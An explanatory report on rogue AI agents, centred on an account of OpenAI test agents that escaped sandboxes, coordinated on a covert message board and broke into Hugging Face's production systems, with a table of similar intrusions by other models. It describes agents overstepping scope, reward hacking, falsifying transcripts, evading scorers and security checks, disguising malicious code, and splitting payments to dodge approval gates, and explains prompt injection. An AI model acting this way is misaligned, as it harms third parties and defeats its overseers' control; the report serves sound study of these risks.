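# Rogue AI agents in financial, power and corporate systems: the operational risk today

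## What an AI agent can reach, and what makes one rogue

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out a series of actions. The model itself, like the one behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. With tools, it can also search the web, send email, run code, change a database record or issue a refund. Unlike traditional software, an agent takes many steps with little human intervention, so an error can have consequences well beyond one conversation, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

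In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Production systems are live systems that real customers or operations depend on.) OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then made further disclosures. Newspapers began to write about "rogue" agents, and the word now covers stolen test answers, deleted databases and imagined bank transfers. These have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

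### The loop and the keys

A language model alone cannot change anything outside its own output. As ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* explains, it can describe a change to a database record but cannot make that change. Developers let the model act by giving it a list of functions and a description of what each one does. When the model outputs a request for one of them, an ordinary program around the model carries it out.

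PromptLayer, a software vendor, describes the cycle for Anthropic's model Claude in its guide *how to build an anthropic agent loop*. The surrounding program sends the model a task, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The program checks the request, executes it and sends back the result. The model reads the result along with everything that came before and responds again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

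Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance. The difference matters for risk because anyone who can read a workflow's code can list the steps it may take, but for an agent they can list only its tools and permissions. The model chooses the order and number of steps as it runs. Anthropic recommends agents for problems whose steps nobody can predict, and warns that errors may compound, because a wrong reading at one step becomes the input to the next.

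An agent with only a few tools can still reach almost everything. *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, an explainer for non-programmers on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a terminal, the window in which a user types commands to a computer. An agent with a terminal can use any program on the machine, install new ones from the internet, or write and run its own.

An AI agent needs a credential to turn text into a payment. A credential is a password, token or key that proves to a system who is acting and what they may do. The program around the model attaches the credential to the request, and the bank's server moves the money after checking that the credential is valid and covers that kind of payment. The server does not receive the reasoning that led to the request. A request to delete a folder, which has no effect in a chat window, may be irreversible when sent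 with an administrator's key. If the key gives access to operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines, a configuration change can affect physical equipment. An agent's reach therefore depends on both its tools and its credentials, including any it finds while it works.

### Paying one invoice

A hypothetical kitchen equipment wholesaler uses an agent in its accounts department to pay the invoices due by Friday. One of them is for $4,180, from a supplier of refrigerator parts. The agent has authority at six points in the process of paying it.

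1. It opens the accounts mailbox and finds the invoice. It can read every message there, and anyone in the world can send one.
2. It looks up the purchase order to confirm that somebody ordered the parts. That takes read access to the company's purchasing records.
3. It compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier file. If it also has permission to edit that file, it controls where every later payment to the supplier goes. This permission looks clerical and is probably the most dangerous of the six after the payment itself.
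4. It submits the payment through the bank's interface. The company has set an approval gate, a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts, for anything above $5,000. This invoice falls below it.
5. It marks the invoice as paid in the ledger. The agent that moved the money now also writes the record of the movement.
6. It files the email and deletes the duplicates.

On Friday afternoon, the manager sees a single line saying the invoice was paid. Scripps News quotes T.J. Marlin, the head of Guardrail Technologies, on the household version of this arrangement, in which a customer gives an agent the credentials to a bank account and it sends $100,000 to the wrong person. Marlin, whose company works in this field, wants limits on the agent, a way to stop it, and a record of what it did. As the fifth point shows, that record is much less useful if the agent can edit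 it.

### Scope, and four ways to do harm

An agent's scope is the systems, data and actions that the people responsible have authorised. It is usually narrower than what the agent's credentials allow. The wholesaler has authorised payments to known suppliers for goods it ordered, with a person's consent above $5,000, but the bank credential may work for a payment to anyone. Least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task needs and only for as long as needed, is an attempt to close that gap. An out-of-scope action is any action outside that scope, whatever the reason for it.

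The reasons differ a great deal, and the invoice agent can illustrate all of them.

An agent may make an honest error, such as misreading a decimal point or paying twice because the first confirmation arrived late. *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean* gives the two common forms: the agent misunderstood the task, or its command had an effect it did not foresee. An honest error can stay within the agent's scope, like the double payment to a legitimate supplier, or go beyond it, as when the agent deletes "duplicates" from a folder that belongs to another department.

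An outsider may hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads. For example, an invoice could include text telling the agent to change the supplier's account number. The attack works because models receive both instructions and data as text and do not reliably tell them apart.

A person with legitimate access to an agent may deliberately misuse it. For example, a clerk could tell the agent to pay a company the clerk owns. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the same danger inside AI companies, where some staff use versions of a model without the public product's guardrails, and a malicious insider could direct one to mount a cyberattack.

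Finally, the agent may take a forbidden route on its own. Suppose an invoice for $7,900 needs approval and the manager is on holiday. The agent splits it into two payments of $3,950 so that neither needs approval. Nobody told it to do this, the email contained no planted text, and its instructions included the approval rule. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) likens this to the genie of folklore, which grants wishes as worded, and gives the hypothetical examples of an agent that saves money on a phone plan by cancelling it, or books a flight by hacking the airline's website. Something close to the flight example has apparently happened. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man's request for a place in a sold-out fitness class led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack.

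Prompt injection and deliberate misuse both involve a person who wants to cause harm, and security departments have long experience with such people. The rest of this report deals mainly with honest error and with agents that choose a forbidden route. It therefore calls an agent "rogue" when it takes out-of-scope actions that no person directed. The term does not imply malice or consciousness, and "choose" means only that the model output one route when others, including stopping, were available.

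Jake Williams, an analyst at the research firm IANS, defines the word differently. He told Scripps News that a rogue agent is one that carries out its task in a way its developer or deployer had not anticipated. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to using surprise as the test, arguing that companies apply "rogue" to actions that were unexpected but not restricted, and that they escape blame by doing so. Higgins's example is a set of OpenAI agents that got into Australian and US government databases, apparently with nothing in place to stop them from hacking outside servers.

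I think Higgins is right that surprise is a poor test of whether an agent is rogue, since an agent can surprise everyone while staying within its authorisation, and can break a rule in a way any auditor would have predicted. But I think Higgins is wrong about restriction, because the absence of a barrier is not permission, and OpenAI had no power to authorise entry into a government's database. Milder cases are harder to judge. When an agent has internet access, vague instructions and no stated limit, reasonable people could disagree about its scope. The complaint about responsibility still holds, because calling an agent rogue doesn't settle who should have prevented what it did.

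A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* makes the related objection that capability is not intent, and that an incident arising from poor containment does not show an AI independently choosing to escape. Both points are compatible with the definition above, which does not require intent. The expert also claims that the system did exactly what it was told. This is harder to accept, because OpenAI set its agents a test, but nobody told them to enter another company's servers to pass it.

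### Why a test can end in a break-in

Training is one explanation for why agents take forbidden routes to a goal. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes the method behind much recent progress. Developers give the model a task whose answer a program can check, run hundreds of attempts, and reinforce every step of each attempt that ends in the right answer. Because the program checks only the final answer, cheating that produces the right answer is reinforced as much as legitimate work.

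The result is reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a route the designers did not intend instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded a clear case in 2025, which *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean* reproduces. OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program that would generate entries for a coding competition, and it altered the scoring function so that every entry counted as successful. Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* also describes the July intrusion as reward hacking and says the models were not rebelling. It is unclear how much of the behaviour this training method explains. Hindustan Times attributes two of the summer's episodes to it, but Sourbut (2026) declines to say why systems go rogue in the LessWrong post *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, and calls the science underdeveloped.

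A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, though few are completely sealed. Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* describes how agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox in the July case. The sandbox had one permitted connection, to an internal service that fetched software packages. The agents escaped through a zero-day flaw in that service, meaning one unknown to the software's maker when it is first exploited, so that no fix exists yet.

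OpenAI had also suspended the restrictions that make its public products refuse hacking requests. In this kind of test, called a reduced-safeguard evaluation, the developer switches off a product's usual protections to measure what the model can do. If the model refused every hacking task, it would score zero and the developer would learn nothing about its ability. But the resulting behaviour is not a direct measure of what a customer's version would do.

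An agent can also cause trouble outside a sandbox without leaving it. The security company Pillar Security found this problem in several coding assistants (cited in Miner, 2026, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*). The agent only had to write a file inside the sandbox, and a trusted program outside would later run it.

### Breaking in and breaking out

"Escaped", like "rogue", is a loose term. Sourbut distinguishes four types of activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone's system, by technical means or trickery. Breaking out is getting past the confinement that an agent's operators set up. Full escape generally means that a model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there, beyond its developer's control. Infiltration, in the ordinary sense of the word, would mean an agent working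 against an organisation from a trusted position within it. Sourbut thinks breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

An AI agent can break out of its sandbox without breaking into someone else's system, and vice versa. The July agents did both. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its test results on the code-sharing site GitHub, but doesn't mention a break-in to anyone's system. Claude reached the production systems of three organisations during tests, but by Miner's account it didn't have to break out, because a misconfiguration had left the internet open to it. Stronger sandboxes would have helped in the first two cases. In the third, the people in charge didn't know that the agent had internet access.

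### What the evidence can bear

Knowledge of these events comes from investigations, disclosures, counts and experiments, and they support different conclusions.

An investigation reconstructs one case from its records. After the July intrusion, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed what had happened inside OpenAI. They found that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had divided up work and shared discoveries, according to The Indian Express. An investigation like this can establish the sequence of events and sometimes the cause, but it cannot show how common such cases are, and it depends on the access the company grants.

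A company's own disclosure is good evidence that an incident happened, since few companies invent embarrassing incidents, but it is weaker evidence about the details. Miner compared the two companies' statements about what happened in July and found that Hugging Face described the entry point as a malicious dataset, while OpenAI described exposed credentials and other vulnerabilities. OpenAI also changed its account, first describing an "internal evaluation" and later giving a timeline that starts with training runs in May.

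Incident counts show that a kind of event recurs. According to 80,000 Hours, METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions in a May 2026 assessment of AI use inside the leading companies. The quality of a count depends on who classifies the incidents and how. For example, the OECD incident monitor entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) is based on a news article, and the explanation for its classification is labelled "AI generated". Unless the number of agents in use is also known, a rising count may reflect more agents or more reporting as easily as worse behaviour.

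Only an experiment gives the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. Scientific American reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Two models accounted for all of these actions, with 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and no agent broke out of a sandbox. The 8% figure therefore describes what those models did with internet access on a particular set of tasks, and a company whose agent pays invoices cannot use it to estimate its own risk.

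## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of rogue agents so far. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026 and published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The dates and most of the technical facts come from OpenAI's report, which the three did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

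### Impossible tasks and a message board

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. During training, agents worked through practice tasks in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the server.

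On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to Google Drive files that it couldn't open from its sandbox. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have a copy, so it left a note on Artifactory asking for an upload. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter post for general readers, quotes the reasoning behind this first note, in which the agent rated the idea unlikely to work. But by 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They were able to use the server as a message board without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credential already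 let them write files.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face user credentials that people had left publicly exposed. They used these credentials to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

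### The June takeover and the restart

On 26 June agents took over Artifactory itself. OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret text called a flag. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials, and used it to turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. One agent then created a permanent account on the server. Over the next week others installed add-ons that let them run commands there.

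On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged something in the research network scanning for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have thought the scanning was a normal part of a hacking test.

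The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders then found the unauthorised account, the add-ons and the altered settings. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

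According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen the board in May and responders had described it in June. The information probably never reached the leaders. OpenAI's staff treated the episode as a break-in through one particular flaw and fixed that flaw. The impossible tasks stayed in the benchmark, as did the models that had learned to look for a way around them.

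### From the restart to Hugging Face's servers

The earliest run in the outside investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, an agent reached a public web page through the rebuilt Artifactory. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and many ran for days.

The agents posted messages on the new board by creating folders and using the folder names as text, which took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible made a folder whose name asked for ideas. Wijk and colleagues found that within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents developed ways to address each other, share files in pieces and reserve equipment. They also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

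On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. The second agent then used further weaknesses in Artifactory to get past OpenAI's network controls. Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. The application ran CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym, and gave the agents a computer to work from outside OpenAI's network.

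On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's server return confidential files when processing it. The files the agent obtained included credentials for production systems. The two companies' first statements differed over the entry point, but the fuller chronology shows that both were right, because the exposed credentials made the malicious upload possible.

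Hundreds of agents now dropped their other projects. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, one of them ran its own command on a Hugging Face server through a second flaw in the same service. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a single server process to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). The boundary failed because the program that opened users' files could be tricked into running commands, and because it ran where it could reach production credentials. Those credentials gave access to further systems, which held more credentials. The uploads alone were not a breach, since Hugging Face has to accept files from its users.

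At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, but could not establish which. The remaining agents continued into 13 July, joining Hugging Face's private network, copying source code and proposing a change to one of its private code repositories before Hugging Face locked them out.

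### The alert of 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Over the following hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Some of these agents, which ran on a different internal model, had found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators again. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

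On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

The alert that exposed the intrusion therefore came six days after it had ended, and was triggered by activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI from its own records, but OpenAI did not detect that its agents were inside another company while they were there.

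### How far it went

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also read private dataset rows, copied some into public datasets and downloaded a 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's account. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped it validate its key findings. During the attack, agents also used four exposed accounts on four services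 outside Hugging Face. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products work, but the agents did copy private material, some of which belonged to Hugging Face users. The change that an agent proposed to Hugging Face's code never reached the live site, and Modal has confirmed that its own platform stayed intact. OpenAI found no sign that any of its systems ran a doctored software image that agents planted in Artifactory.

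### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) said in its disclosure of 21 July that the models were fixed on solving ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face's database to copy the solutions. In Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, the motive was stranger, since the agents on the board already knew how to produce the correct answers by the time of the attack.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. An agent with an impossible task had nothing useful to do within its scope, but it had a large budget to keep trying.

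Within hours of the board's creation, agents worked out from public material how the benchmark generates its flags. Any agent could then compute the flag for its own task. But the paper describing ExploitGym mentions a second check, which tests whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. Some agents had read the paper and expected a scoring program to read the transcript of each run (the log of the agent's actions) and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. On the board, an agent whose transcript already contained a computed flag counted as "poisoned".

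OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. An agent that simply submitted the computed flag would have passed.

Instead, hundreds of agents worked to deceive a scorer that did not exist. Some tried to replace the target software with an exploitable version. Others tried to falsify their transcripts or tamper with the grading. The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. One coordinating agent also pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's network hosted the test targets, but it seems to have stopped when other agents found no sign of that.

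To test this explanation, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records from private datasets. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and the private data for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier run could serve either one. Stronger evidence for their account is that agents kept attacking when they already had the flags. OpenAI also reports this, but in the same post it still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver.

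Not all of the agents' behavior was aimed at raising their own scores. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to give the others information. For these experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large remaining budget expressed concern in its reasoning about ending its run early, then agreed to do so. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that the models' training in teamwork could have carried over to the board, where messages from other agents may have looked like instructions.

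### What the agents wrote about their scope

The evidence on whether the agents knew they were out of scope comes from their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This text may not fully explain an action, but it shows which considerations the model put into words.

ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the specified vulnerability. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same, according to its reasoning. Honest error does not plausibly explain the behavior of agents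 that wrote such things.

Few agents refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that came across the malicious datasets, judged the activity malicious and kept away. A second agent had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

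An agent had found email credentials in the hijacked Modal application and asked on the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent, with the handle 38148C, vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent complied. Although 38148C objected to deceiving a researcher, it was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset.

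No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One dismissed the idea because reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to alert anyone, though they did not look for one.

Many agents were interested in hiding their actions, mostly from a scorer they imagined. At least 20% wrote about altering their transcripts, and about 7% managed to make the transcript show a false result for some command, in what appear to have been small tests. Agents also wrote about getting around automated security checks at both companies. Signs that agents deceived people were much weaker, but the agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code labelled it as temporary diagnostics.

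### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI draws one set of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.

Once agents controlled the shared package server, there were too few barriers between them and the internet. OpenAI concludes that a boundary needs several controls that fail independently, and says in its report that it is rebuilding its research environments on that principle. It also concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

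OpenAI names four alignment problems: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It traces several to training. In one practice task, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that fed into the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. In the July evaluation, the more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

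These findings don't fit well with OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that needed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact combination may have been rare, but the individual factors were not. Broken tasks turn up regularly in large training runs, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", which fits its own evidence better.

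### The outside investigation and its limits

Calls for an independent account began within days of the disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

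OpenAI and the three outside investigators agreed terms on 29 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI kept considerable control over what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training in May and the takeover of its own cluster on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR had earlier described what such an investigation could cover, and this one omitted three of those topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how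 training produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public has only OpenAI's account of those matters, including the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Delangue had asked for much more. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff did not want to discourage other firms from inviting investigators in. Wijk and colleagues write that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that they stand by their findings.

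Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers could not read everything themselves and delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described the disguised code change at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

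Despite these weaknesses, the record of who posted what is solid. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to the probable agent. An early set of about 285 transcripts held only around 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI supplied the rest for the third visit. The less reliable findings, such as the near absence of attempts to deceive people, depend on a model searching for something rare or subtle.

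### What the case can show about deployed agents

Most companies will never run anything like the July experiment. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests, and the agents' task was to hack. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype trained to persist and to work in groups, and some agents had reasoning budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and standing instructions of the company's commercial products. OpenAI also argues that its production monitoring would have flagged the attack. The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI and covers only one benchmark. If it holds up, the software and instructions around a model greatly affect how likely it is to attack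 outside systems, and a customer who builds an agent with other software or less thorough instructions cannot assume the same protection.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the closer comparison because customers use that model, though with its safeguards on. Its agents were only a small share of the attackers, but one reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. This shows that a commercial model was capable of these actions and would join in the attack when its safeguards were reduced.

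Some parts of the story did not depend on a hacking test. The agent that first tried to get out through Artifactory, on 8 May, had to fill in a spreadsheet and could not open a link. A deployed agent in that position would have better safeguards and would probably be less persistent, but such tasks are common in office work. Agents at many companies also share services and credentials, and some will come across passwords that other people have left exposed.

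The incident does not establish what share of agents would join an attack elsewhere. The 700 attackers were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but nearly all of those on the message board when the attack began. Which proportion better predicts how another company's agents would behave depends on whether those agents can find each other and how often they meet a task they cannot finish.

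## Other intrusions by agents in tests and training

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar intrusions. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. More disclosures followed in August and September. The table below lists ten cases.

The facts about Claude come from two accounts by Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and a longer assessment published in September revises the July explanation and adds a fourth case. AISI's *Incident Report* covers the institute's own tests. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, lists the Google, Meta and Australian cases but classifies them under headings instead of narrating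 them, so some facts are missing and are marked with a dash. The wiki case comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *Rogue AI agent went off script to secretly mine cryptocurrency without permission*, describes the mining agent, which is probably ROME, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Agent and date | Task | Boundary that failed | What it did outside | Who noticed, and when | Harm |
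|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Retrieve a hidden text from a practice machine | Test network had an open route to the internet | Took administrator control of a third party's machine | Anthropic, August 2026 | Read one person's data, collected credentials, changed settings |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 (four runs) | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat app | Open internet; a real company had nearly the same name | Attacked the real company's application | Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | Took several hundred rows of live data; deleted user records |
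| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Break into a fictional company | Open internet; a security firm's scanner leaked its credentials | Published a malicious software package | Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | Code ran on 15 systems; agent entered one firm's live database |
| Anthropic research model, 2026 | Retrieve a hidden text from a practice machine | Open internet; the company's application was poorly secured | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | Copied files and left a remote-control script |
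| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, 25–28 July 2026 | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | AISI had allowed internet access and relied on the agents to stay on task | Tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, using fake identities | AISI's security team, 28 July 2026 | None found |
| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | A test by the firm Irregular | Open internet, an exposed credential, a clash with a real target | Made three intrusions into real systems | Public in August 2026 | — |
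| Meta's Muse Spark, July 2026 | A test by Irregular | Open internet, a misconfiguration, a clash with a real target | Acted on a real system | Public in August 2026 | — |
| OpenAI agent, 18 June 2026 | — | Open internet, an exposed or shared credential, loose permissions | Reached an Australian government portal | OpenAI, 11 August 2026 | — |
| OpenAI agents, May 2026 | Training tasks | Open internet; a public wiki | Used a German wiki as a message board | Outside researchers, who published on 4 September 2026 | Filled a dormant site with about 17,000 posts |
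| Probably Alibaba's ROME, reported March 2026 | Training tasks | Limits on outside connections | Mined cryptocurrency; opened a hidden connection to an outside machine | Its developers, during training | Diverted computing power |

Irregular, which builds security tests for AI companies, was involved in six of the ten rows, so those six should not count as independent findings about how often test environments leak.

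### Tests that misled the agent

The tests Irregular built for Anthropic were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden text. Anthropic told the agent in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the agent did have internet access, and neither company knew. The prompts set no limit on where the agent could look, and the evaluations were run with reduced safeguards. A single agent worked on each run, for between 10 and 34 hours.

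Anthropic had therefore told its agents that they could not reach any live server. This makes an honest mistake a plausible explanation for what followed, though it fits some cases much better than others.

It fits the early version of Opus 4.6 fairly well. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it found a third party's machine and treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic found that only 1% of the agent's reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machine belonged to someone outside the test.

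The research model lost its target too, because the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company. Later it recognised the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. For the September assessment, its researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company as real. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

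When researchers interrupted replays of the attack to question Opus 4.7, it identified its target as a real company in 89% of its answers, and in 75% it also claimed to have authorisation. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Evidence that the site belonged to a long-established business only reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the site from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model at least, a sentence about scope in the original prompt might have prevented the intrusion.

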